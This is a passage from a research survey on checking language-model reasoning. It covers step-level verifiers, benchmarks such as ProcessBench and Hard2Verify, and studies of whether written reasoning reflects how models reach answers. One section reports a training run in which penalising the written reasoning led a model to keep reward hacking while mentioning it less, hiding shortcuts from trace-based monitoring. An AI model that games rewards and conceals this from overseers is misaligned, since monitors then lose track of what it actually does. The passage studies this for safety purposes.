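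Qwen3-8B, the newer model, is better than Llama-3.3-70B because it locates more errors. On Omni-MATH, the hardest source, Qwen3-8B located 53.8% of the errors and accepted 73.4% of the sound solutions, while Llama-3.3-70B located 29.0% and accepted 88.0%.

Specialised training also helps. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open 20-billion-parameter model on a mixture of 2.5 million evaluation examples. The resulting model, FARE-20B, almost matches GPT-5 on *ProcessBench* when both get the same prompt. In the same comparison, ActPRM-7B, a small PRM, scores 76.0.

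### Graph of Verification

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of what checking a trace in pieces involves. Its method, GoV, needs no training because an ordinary language model does the checking. Users choose the size of each unit, either a single statement or a whole paragraph. They also choose how much context to give the model with each unit, either only the premises that unit needs or everything that has passed so far.

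The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the trace as a graph, with an arrow from each premise to the statement that depends on it. The arrows must not form a loop, since a statement cannot support itself.
2. Put the units in an order where every premise comes before its conclusion.
3. Ask the model about each unit in turn, in a separate call, with the chosen context.
4. Stop at the first unit that fails and report its position.

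If $P(c)$ is the set of premises of a statement $c$, and $V(c)$ is true when the model accepts the inference to $c$, the rule is

$$T(c) = V(c) \wedge \bigwedge_{p\in P(c)} T(p)$$

A statement passes only if all its premises have passed and the inference is sound. If a single unit covers the whole trace, GoV is equivalent to reading the trace in one pass.

Fang and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about Mario, who has six sled dogs with four legs each and buys snowshoes at 12 dollars a pair. The solution counts 24 legs but states that each pair is for one leg, which gives 24 pairs and 288 dollars. A pair covers two legs, so the right answer is 12 pairs, or 144 dollars. When the model checked the whole solution in one pass, it marked every paragraph accurate. With GoV, it was given the first two paragraphs as established facts and had to check only the third. It identified the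 mistake about pairs and stopped there.

Checking small units with minimal context locates the first mistake most precisely, but it depends on identifying the right premises. If the method leaves out a premise, a sound step looks unfounded. Mukherjee and colleagues' Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains (PARC, 2025) takes this risk because it has a language model extract each step's premises before checking the step. For ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues prefer to check whole paragraphs, with all the earlier paragraphs as context.

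### The number triangle

To test the smallest units, Fang and colleagues used a task where the premises are never in doubt. Starting from a row of four-digit numbers, adding each pair of neighbours gives the next row, and the rows form a triangle that ends in a single number. Eight starting numbers need $7+6+5+4+3+2+1 = 28$ additions. A program generated 500 triangles of each size and, with a 50% chance, changed one digit in one of the sums. The verifier had to find the first wrong addition.

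| Model | 8 numbers, one pass (F1) | 8 numbers, each addition checked separately (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.5 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.9 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.5 | 98.1 |

With only two starting numbers, and so one addition, Qwen2.5-72B scored 99.6 in one pass and 98.7 with GoV, so it can clearly add. But it fails at checking 28 sums in one response, even though the prompt told it to review the solution piece by piece and its responses seemed to do so. Fang and colleagues call this checking unfaithful to the reasoning shown in the response.

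Zhou and colleagues offer a possible explanation from a different experiment. Just before Qwen3-8B writes its check of a step, its internal activations already indicate whether it tends to accept or reject that step. Shifting the activations one way cut missed errors on MATH problems by up to 33.3%, and shifting them the other way cut false alarms by up to 56.5%. The written check may therefore partly justify a verdict the model had already reached.

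Separate checks have a weakness of their own, which is that false alarms accumulate. Suppose the checker catches every wrong sum but rejects a correct one with probability $a$. A sound triangle then passes all 28 checks with probability $(1-a)^{28}$. In a faulty triangle, the checker must accept every sum before the error, and if the error is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance of this is

$$A_f = \frac{1-(1-a)^{28}}{28a}$$

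With $a = 0.001$, the two accuracies are 97.2% and 98.7%, for an F1 of about 98. With $a = 0.035$, they fall to 36.9% and 64.4%, for an F1 of about 47. A checker that judges more than 96% of individual sums correctly can still do no better than one-pass reading.

The comparison is also uneven because GoV generates much more text. In a cost analysis on 500 triangles, Qwen2.5-32B wrote about 150 tokens per triangle in one pass and about 2,800 with GoV, which cost roughly nine times as much. Some of the improvement may come from the extra text rather than from the division into parts.

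### Checking ordinary solutions

On *ProcessBench*, Fang and colleagues used paragraphs as units. The table gives F1 scores, with the one-pass result before the GoV result.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 → 58.0 | 34.6 → 55.0 | 32.7 → 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.3 → 72.9 | 55.2 → 69.2 | 44.0 → 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.8 → 78.1 | 49.4 → 72.7 | 35.9 → 65.2 |
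| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.6 → 80.3 | 60.7 → 75.2 | 48.9 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.6 → 78.6 | 54.4 → 71.5 | 46.0 → 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 59.7 → 74.3 | 63.9 → 72.6 | 56.8 → 62.0 |

Scores rose in 17 of the 18 cases and stayed the same for Llama-3.3-70B on GSM8K. The paper's text gives Qwen2.5-32B's score on OlympiadBench as 62.2 instead of 65.2, which is the result of combining the two accuracies behind the score.

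Most of the larger models improved by locating more errors, but they also rejected more sound solutions on the harder problems. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-32B went from locating 22.4% of errors to 55.0%, while the share of sound solutions it passed fell from 90.0% to 79.9%. Llama-3.3-70B had a larger drop, from 90.0% of sound solutions passed to 64.6%, as the share of errors it located rose from 30.9% to 57.0%. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid rejecting sound solutions might reasonably prefer the one-pass version of Llama-3.3-70B.

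GoV also beat PARC wherever both had results. On MATH, for example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 75.2 with GoV and 66.5 with PARC. On GSM8K, the same model scored 74.1 with PARC, slightly below the 75.6 it reached in one pass, so dividing a trace does not guarantee improvement. The comparison is loose because Fang and colleagues took PARC's scores from its authors' public replies to reviewers and the one-pass scores from the *ProcessBench* leaderboard.

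### Where an error starts and where it shows

A verifier that reads forward and stops at the first bad step it detects can stop too late. Suppose a model answers the pens question in four steps, writing that twelve pens make 3 packs, that 3 packs cost 6 dollars, that 25% of 6 is 1.50, and that the price is therefore 4.50, or 1.50 for each pack of four. A verifier that misses the mistake in step 1 may find nothing wrong until step 4, where the packs of four contradict the question. The error's origin is step 1, but its exposure, where it becomes visible, is step 4.

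Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, built a method around this distinction. They call it Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO). Like GoV it needs no training, and it works in three stages:

1. Check every step in two directions. The incoming check asks whether the step follows from the problem and the steps accepted so far, as GoV does. The outgoing check asks whether the step is a valid basis for the next one.
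2. If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, split it and its successor into smaller pieces and look again. The first step that fails the incoming check or this closer look marks the exposure.
3. Have the model propose likely origins anywhere in the trace and keep up to five candidates, including the exposed step. Rewrite each candidate, run the checks on the new version, and let the model choose the origin in light of the results.

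One example concerns a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. Step 2 of the trace gives a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 are plausible remarks about genes and immune cells, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a diuretic and beta cells produce insulin. GoV flagged step 5, while PRO flagged step 2.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding the outgoing check can make detection earlier but never later. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the combined detector stops at the first failure of either check. An earlier alarm is not necessarily correct, however. Forward reading alone can still find the first mistake. In the pens example, step 1 is wrong given the question alone, so a perfect checker would stop there. Later steps are useful because real checkers miss some errors, which can then be detected from their consequences.

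The rewriting test in the third stage is less convincing. If PRO corrects step 1 to "4 packs", the new step contradicts step 2, where 3 packs still cost 6 dollars. A correct repair to the step where the error began can therefore fail the outgoing check. PRO leaves the final choice to the model's overall judgement, which may compensate for this.

### What PRO gains, and what one pass costs

In Wang and colleagues' results for the 400 grade-school solutions in *ProcessBench*, PRO hardly differs from GoV. Combining the two accuracies for each model gives PRO an F1 of 79.1 against GoV's 79.3 with Qwen2.5-32B, 83.2 against 82.1 with Qwen2.5-72B, and 80.1 against 79.1 with Llama-3.3-70B.

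The medical test used 450 publicly available reasoning traces, half of them with a planted error. PRO had the best F1 on these traces with all four models. It reached 51.2 with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 41.2 for GoV and 30.1 for one pass. With Llama-3.3-70B, it located 27.1% of the errors, compared with 12.4% for GoV.

DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest model they tested, behaved differently from the others:

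| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grade school: errors located (%) | Grade school: sound traces passed (%) | F1 | Medicine: errors located (%) | Medicine: sound traces passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 80.7 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| PARC | 77.8 | 82.9 | 80.3 | 23.6 | 68.4 | 35.1 |
| GoV | 79.7 | 95.3 | 86.8 | 33.8 | 59.1 | 43.0 |
| PRO | 80.7 | 95.3 | 87.4 | 42.2 | 48.9 | 45.3 |

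On the grade-school problems, one-pass reading and PRO each located 167 of 207 errors, two more than GoV. In medicine, one-pass reading located the most, 101 of 225, compared with 95 for PRO and 76 for GoV. Judged only by the number of errors located, dividing the trace appears to have no benefit.

However, one-pass reading raised more false alarms than GoV or PRO. It rejected 40 of the 193 sound grade-school solutions, while GoV and PRO each rejected 9. In medicine, it rejected 150 of the 225 unmodified traces, compared with 115 for PRO and 92 for GoV. Some of the medical alarms may be justified, because the test treats every unmodified trace as error-free, but a model-written trace can contain mistakes that nobody planted.

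Evidence on why PRO works is mixed. With Qwen2.5-32B on grade-school problems, removing only the closer look lowered F1 from 79.1 to 64.5, and removing only the final choice among candidates lowered it to 57.8. Removing both of these and the outgoing check gave 68.6, which is higher than removing either one alone. The outgoing check apparently does harm unless the later stages filter out its false alarms. GoV, which has none of these three additions, also scored slightly higher than full PRO with this model.

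Wang and colleagues repeated the number triangle with Llama-3.3-70B. With eight starting numbers, GoV scored 46.6 and PRO 56.5. The researchers attribute the growing gap on larger triangles to errors that spread before they become detectable. But each addition is right or wrong on its own, so a checker can detect an error before it spreads. A simpler explanation is that PRO's extra checks withdraw some of the false alarms that build up over 28 sums. If GoV checked the sums one by one here too, a false-alarm rate of 3.5% per sum would be enough to explain its score. Qwen2.5-72B's score of 98.1 would then depend heavily on how reliably that model adds.

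### Which errors verifiers miss

A first-error score doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. PRMBench, which Song and colleagues released in 2025, does. As Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, describe it, the test has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels and nine categories in three groups:

| Group | What the verifier must notice or tolerate |
|---|---|
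| Simplicity | redundant steps; circular arguments |
| Soundness | false claims; contradictions between steps; rules from the wrong domain; unwarranted confidence |
| Sensitivity | missing conditions; deceptively plausible errors; correct solutions by a different method, which it should accept |

The score, PRMScore, combines an F1 for correct steps with an F1 for wrong ones. In the comparison by Pala and colleagues, *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM scored 47.0, GPT-4o 66.8 and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 with reasoning 68.8. Nearly all the models accepted alternative solutions easily, with scores mostly above 97, but detecting redundant steps was much harder. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels, scored 78.5 on unwarranted confidence but only 49.0 on redundancy. This is unsurprising because a redundant step can be true, and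 training a PRM to judge validity doesn't teach it to penalize redundancy.

Pala and colleagues built a PRM that predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency before scoring the step. It reached 67.7 on PRMBench, compared with 64.9 for a version that made all the predictions at once. It scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench (67.7 to 65.5) but lower on *ProcessBench* (69.5 to 73.5), so the two tests evidently measure somewhat different skills. According to Pandit and colleagues, a language model inserted PRMBench's errors into correct solutions, so they may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own.

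### A harder test

*Hard2Verify*, the set of Olympiad solutions from Pandit and colleagues, contains only natural mistakes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, to 80 problems from competitions held in 2024 or later. A step that invokes a theorem counts as wrong if the solution doesn't state and apply the theorem properly. Verifiers that did well on *ProcessBench* did badly here:

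| Verifier | *ProcessBench* F1 | *Hard2Verify* first-error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-5 led with 69.7 when asked directly where the first mistake was, followed by the open model gpt-oss-120B with 60.6. FARE-20B, which nearly matched GPT-5 on *ProcessBench*, reached only 41.5 in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. A high *ProcessBench* score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can find mistakes in the reasoning of current models.

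Many of the missed errors are incomplete arguments. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a general identity but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. Detection also depends on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at catching Claude Sonnet 4's errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at catching Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

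Prompting a weak verifier to be stricter doesn't help much. With the standard prompt, Qwen3-8B passed 94.0% of the sound solutions in *Hard2Verify* and located 12.8% of the errors. A more critical prompt raised the share of errors located to 18.0% but lowered the share of sound solutions passed to 78.6%. Zhou and colleagues did better by combining the step checks with a judgement of the whole solution. A small classifier estimates whether the solution is correct, and the method then shifts the verifier's activations towards strictness or leniency accordingly. With FARE-20B, this raised the share of errors located from 28.5% to 37.3% and the share of sound solutions passed from 76.2% to 81.0%, for an F1 of 51.1.

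### Does decomposition still help stronger verifiers?

Fang and colleagues tested models that don't reason at length before giving a verdict. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) ran the comparison on *ProcessBench* with models that do. It also kept the number of model calls similar for both methods. The solutions average about 7.6 steps, so checking each step separately takes about as many calls as judging the whole trace eight times and taking a majority vote.

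| Model | One pass | Eight passes with a vote | Separate check of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 |

Separate checks scored higher in every overall comparison, but the two models that already did well in one pass gained only 4.8 and 3.1 points. The gains over eight passes were smaller still, at 2.5 and 0.8 points. On the grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 80.3 with separate checks, down from 83.9 in one pass. Decomposition therefore still helps better verifiers, but by less, and on short, easy solutions the benefit can disappear.

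Separate checks may also help different judges for different reasons. Weaker judges are too lenient in one pass, and separate checks help them find more errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 was too strict, and on grade-school problems separate checks helped it by removing false alarms. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found similar strictness in GPT-5.5, a more recent model, when it judged whole proofs. The model rejected 95 valid proofs, 98.9% of them through excessive strictness, and its F1 of 58.0 was no better than the 58.6 of the older GPT-5.2. It also missed many errors of kinds it seldom made in its own proofs.

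If this pattern holds, separate checks could help the newest models mainly by wrongly rejecting fewer correct solutions. The experiments here have not tested this, because they compare one pass with separate calls on Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, GPT-4.1 nano, QwQ-32B, the smaller DeepSeek-R1 distillations and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not on GPT-5 or any later frontier model. The closest evidence is that GPT-5 gained six points on *Hard2Verify* by giving a verdict on every step, but it did so within a single pass.

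## How closely does the quality of the steps track the final answer?

Outcome labels and rollout labels are both based on the final answer, so their reliability depends on how well that answer reflects the quality of the reasoning. A wrong answer nearly always means that some step is wrong, but a right answer is much weaker evidence that the steps are sound, especially on hard problems. Even when a step is valid, the model might have reached the same answer without it.

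### Right answers from faulty reasoning

For each source of problems in *ProcessBench*, their test set of expert-labelled solutions, Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The labels therefore show how many of the right answers came with a faulty step:

| Source | Solutions with a right answer | With a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
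| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Eight models from 2024 wrote the Omni-MATH solutions: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, each with 7 and 72 billion. No model had a notably higher rate than the others, and the rate rose with difficulty for all of them. The researchers left the least accurate models out of the two hardest sources, so weak models don't explain the increase.

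Part of the increase may come from counting a step as an error when its justification is missing. Grade-school arithmetic needs little justification, but an Olympiad solution can state a true result without proving it. The annotators did not have to record the type of each error, so the 51.8% combines false steps with unproved ones.

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate in two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, both trained with rewards for correct answers. The models solved 146 competition problems with short answers, and graduate students in mathematics judged their reasoning. Three experts in turn reviewed each label.

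| Source | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, the share was 49.6%. The answer is a poor test of the reasoning on these problems. Calling a solution sound whenever its answer was correct would give the right verdict on 87 of the 146 solutions (the 58 sound ones and the 29 with wrong answers), while calling every solution unsound would give the right verdict on 88.

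The annotators recorded guessing as one type of error, in which a solution generalizes a pattern from a few examples without proof. Patterns in small cases often hold in general, so a guess can easily produce the right number. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to training that rewards only outcomes. That is plausible, but they did not compare these models with any trained differently.

The gap can also be much smaller. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems. Thirteen judges graded them, all of whom had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. For one set of 112 problems with short answers, the judges graded only solutions with the right answer, checking whether the proof was also correct. Requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% from its final-answer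 accuracy, and o3's by almost 30%. A ranking based on answers alone would not show this difference.

A second judge graded about a tenth of the corpus, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, then

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

which gives a $p$ of about 5%. This is not negligible beside a gap of 8%. However, most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so grading mistakes probably hide more flawed proofs than they create, and the true gaps may be slightly larger.

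The rates of faulty reasoning from these projects are not directly comparable because the grading standards, problems and models differ. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges which minor omissions to accept, while Guo and colleagues counted reasoning with any logical gap as unsound.

### Wrong answers from sound reasoning

In the reverse case, only the last step of the trace is wrong. Suppose a model correctly works out that twelve pens make 4 packs, the packs cost 8 dollars and the discount is 2 dollars, but then writes that the price is 7 dollars. A final-answer check fails the trace, and an ORM trained on every token would learn to label all four steps incorrect. Step labels would mark only the last step as wrong. Rollout labels would probably do the same, because nearly every continuation from the end of the third step would give 6 dollars.

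Whether this is sound reasoning with a wrong answer depends on whether the line that states the answer counts as a step. If it does, the trace contains a wrong step. A wrong answer with no wrong step would then have to come from outside the reasoning, such as a mistake in the reference answer or an error that the annotators missed. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues found such cases in fewer than 1% of solutions, mostly at Olympiad level, and discarded them. In the counts from Guo and colleagues, all 58 sound solutions have right answers, although the annotators may have treated a wrong answer as proof of unsound reasoning.

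Most failures also begin before the last step. In the Olympiad-level parts of *ProcessBench*, faulty solutions average about nine steps, and many of the first errors occur between the second and sixth. A verifier that checks only the last step would miss these errors, even if it correctly predicted that the answer was wrong.

### Which steps change the answer

Researchers also use LLM judges to pick out the steps that matter most in a trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether those steps are the ones that change the answer. They measured a step's importance by having the model continue its own trace from just before the step and from just after it. Let $V_i$ be the share of continuations from the end of step $i$ that reach the same final answer as the original trace. The importance of step $i$ is then

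$$A_i = V_i - V_{i-1}$$

A positive value means the step made the trace's eventual answer more likely. This measure counts continuations that reach the same answer as the trace, right or wrong, while rollout labels count those that reach the right answer.

In the original pens trace, 9 of 10 continuations gave 6 dollars after step 2 and 7 of 10 did after step 3, so step 3 has an importance of −0.2. Step 1, which works out that twelve pens make 4 packs, might have an importance near zero. The solution needs that step, but if the model nearly always gets it right, writing it down doesn't change the likely answer. A step's measured importance is therefore different from its validity and its logical necessity.

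Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to recent editions of AIME, a US competition. Three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) each wrote 10 responses per problem with their long "thinking" mode turned off. The researchers split the responses at blank lines and sampled 50 continuations at each step. They also ran the smallest model on three of the benchmarks with thinking turned on.

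Even with 50 continuations per step, the difference between two neighbouring shares can have a standard error of 0.1. To reduce this noise, the researchers looked for points where the share moved to a new level and stayed there, which let them pool continuations from many steps. They called a step consequential if it had at least a 95% probability of changing the share by more than 0.1.

Consequential steps were rare. They made up about 2% of all steps in the smallest model's responses without thinking. They can look much like other steps. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and went back to check. The first check did not change the likely answer, while the second found a wrong sign and raised the share of matching continuations from about 52% to 94%.

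Four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, then rated the importance of each step from the text alone. The researchers also fine-tuned the same models into critics that predict this importance. Because the labels come from a limited number of continuations, even a perfect judge could not match them exactly. The researchers estimated this limit, the noise ceiling, by using half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half.

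The best prompted judge, Qwen3.6-27B, ranked steps better than chance, but its score was one ninth of the ceiling on problems from the main benchmarks and one sixth on AMC 23, a competition held out for testing. The critics did better, mainly on responses with wrong answers. The table shows what share of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important were consequential. Picking steps at random would give about 0.02.

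| Responses | Critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, main benchmarks | 0.55–0.60 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Wrong answer, AMC 23 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Right answer, main benchmarks | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |
| Right answer, AMC 23 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.56 |

In responses with wrong answers, the step that states the final answer was the type most often consequential. It is easy to recognise, which may explain the good results on those responses. Du and colleagues suggest that, without thinking, the model often makes up a wrong answer at the end. This resembles the slip in the pens example, but it doesn't show that the earlier steps were sound.

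When the answer is right, the text of the reasoning seems to carry little information about which steps mattered. The experiment used only fairly small judges, so a frontier model might find more. But size alone may not help much, since a 1.7-billion-parameter critic did about as well as a 27-billion-parameter one on the main benchmarks. Step-level verifiers can still be good at judging validity, but a high validity score, or a judge's opinion that a step was crucial, is weak evidence that the step changed the answer.

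The researchers also tracked how likely the right answer was throughout each response. With thinking turned on, the right answer was more likely than not at every step in 61% of the smallest model's responses, compared with 24% without thinking. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But every continuation contains its own reasoning, so a high share of correct continuations at the start shows only that the model reliably solves the problem. The model might still need to write out the reasoning each time.

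### When the model settles on an answer

One way to find out whether a model already has its answer is to look at its internal activations. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this for nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. They compared when each model appeared to settle on the answer with when the answer appeared in its trace:

1. Split the trace into steps with a rule-based parser.
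2. At the end of each step, convert the model's activations directly into probabilities for the next token, a technique that interpretability researchers call the logit lens.
3. Count the model as committed if the correct answer's token has a probability above 0.3.
4. Search the text so far for the correct answer, and count the answer as stated if it appears.
5. Count the step as aligned if both results are yes or both are no.

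If $p_t$ is the probability after step $t$, and $c_t$ is 1 if the answer has appeared by then and 0 if not, the share of aligned steps in a trace of $T$ steps is

$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathbf{1}(p_t > 0.3) = c_t\right]$$

Agreement averaged 61.9% across all combinations of model and benchmark, and varied more between benchmarks than between models. It ranged from 4.4%, for Qwen2.5-32B on the planning benchmark ProsQA, to 91.6%, for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. Accuracy can be high even when agreement is low. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.3% of the ProsQA questions correctly, with agreement of only 32.9%.

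In 58.0% of the mismatches Li and colleagues detected, the text continued while the answer's probability hardly changed. They call these "confabulated steps". When they replaced the text of steps that fell only into this category, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut the trace off at such a step than when they cut it off at a random step. These tests are better evidence than the timing alone that much of this text does not affect the answer.

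The proxy for commitment tracks the probability of the correct answer, not of whichever answer the model favours. If a model settles early on a wrong answer, the proxy stays low and the correct answer may never appear in the text, so every step counts as aligned. The text search can also make agreement look too low. If the pens trace had included the statement that half of twelve is 6, the search could have counted the price as stated long before the model worked it out. Low agreement therefore does not always mean that the model committed early.

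The logit lens can also miss an answer that spans several tokens or that the activations encode in a more complex way. Li and colleagues checked it against Patchscopes, another method for reading activations, and the two agreed on about 75% of steps. They also removed the direction that represents the answer from the activations, which changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. This suggests the signal influences the output, but the 55% figure comes from a test on 20 problems with the strongest of several settings.

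The 61.9% therefore measures timing and doesn't mean that the other 38.1% of steps are false. A step that follows the model's commitment can still be valid, and a PRM trained on validity should give it a high score. Researchers go wrong when they interpret that score as evidence that the step helped produce the answer.

### Faithfulness of steps and of whole traces

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that actually led to the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested faithfulness by changing the reasoning and observing what the model did next. Their benchmark has 7,186 items across seven tasks, including mathematics, code, law and paper review. The test works as follows:

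1. The model answers a question normally.
2. The researchers insert a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there.
3. An LLM judge identifies which answer the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer each support, in both responses.

The output counts as faithful if both responses are consistent, with an explicit reason for any change of position, and the inserted argument changes the position of either the reasoning or the answer. In the pens example, a model might follow an inserted claim that pens come in packs of four but still answer 6 dollars without explaining why. That output would count as unfaithful even though the answer is right.

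Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent. Once Han and colleagues controlled for the model and the task, the link between accuracy and faithfulness was weak and not statistically significant. However, if the second condition is taken literally, a model fails when it openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original reasoning and answer, because the argument had no lasting effect. The 49.7% may therefore include some successful corrections.

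*RFEval* treats all the reasoning as one block, although its definition would also allow checking each step. A single score for the whole block can show that the reasoning and the answer disagree, which may be enough to compare models or flag outputs for review. Finding where they diverge requires step-level scores. However, false alarms can accumulate over many steps, as in the number triangle, so a per-step test could report more unfaithfulness than a whole-block test simply because it makes more judgements.

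### What happens when training penalises the trace

These results come from models that were not trained to satisfy the test. A trace score becomes less reliable once it is used in training, because the model can learn to write traces that score well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

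The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), and describe a small run that was not part of any production model. Over training, wording about reward hacking (gaining reward through unintended shortcuts) became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the wording stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though it is only a single comparison.

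Let $h$ be the share of solutions that take a shortcut, and $m$ the share of those whose reasoning mentions it. A penalty that relies on the written reasoning can only catch

$$\text{visible shortcuts} = h \times m$$

The model can reduce this penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. In Google's run, $m$ fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the 26% increase in suspicious solutions is a fair estimate of the change in $h$, mentioned shortcuts fell by about 10% while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

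The same problem affects any score that depends only on the trace. A whole-chain judge and a PRM both read only what the model wrote, and splitting the text into steps does not reveal what the model left out. A model trained with a PRM could learn to write valid steps that have little to do with how it reached its answer. Rewarding only the final answer puts less direct pressure on the wording of the trace, but it also rewards correct answers with faulty reasoning, which are common on hard problems.

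Dragan and Popa say the run illustrates why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The researchers noticed the problem because they examined the solutions as well as the traces. If they had tracked only the wording of the traces, they would have concluded that reward hacking was declining.

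## In mathematics, do step scores select better solutions?

On hard problems, a correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning, so a verifier trained on step labels should select better solutions than one trained on answers. Two early experiments testing this seemed to disagree. The first found almost no difference in final answers, and the second found a clear advantage for step labels.

### School word problems

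*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, made the first broad comparison in 2022. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, the grade-school dataset, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution still contains a wrong step. Annotators estimated trace error from 200 correctly answered problems per model.

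The researchers trained the ORM on 96 sampled solutions to each training problem, about 680,000 in all. They had human step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started the PRM from the ORM's parameters and trained it on those labels. At test time, the generator wrote 96 solutions per problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted by its verifier score. The researchers then took the highest-scoring solution that gave the winning answer.

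| How the generator learned | How they chose the solution | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| From its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| From its own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |

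The two verifiers practically tied. The PRM's lead in final-answer error is about nine of the 1,319 test problems. The difference in trace error is also small compared with the disagreement between annotators. The ORM's trace error of 4.4% becomes 0.6% if both annotators must mark an error and 8.3% if one is enough.

The type of feedback mattered much more for training the generator. With majority voting, the two generators had similar final-answer errors, but the one that learned only from right answers had a far higher trace error. One of its solutions correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, even though an earlier step stated that there are 2 days in a day.

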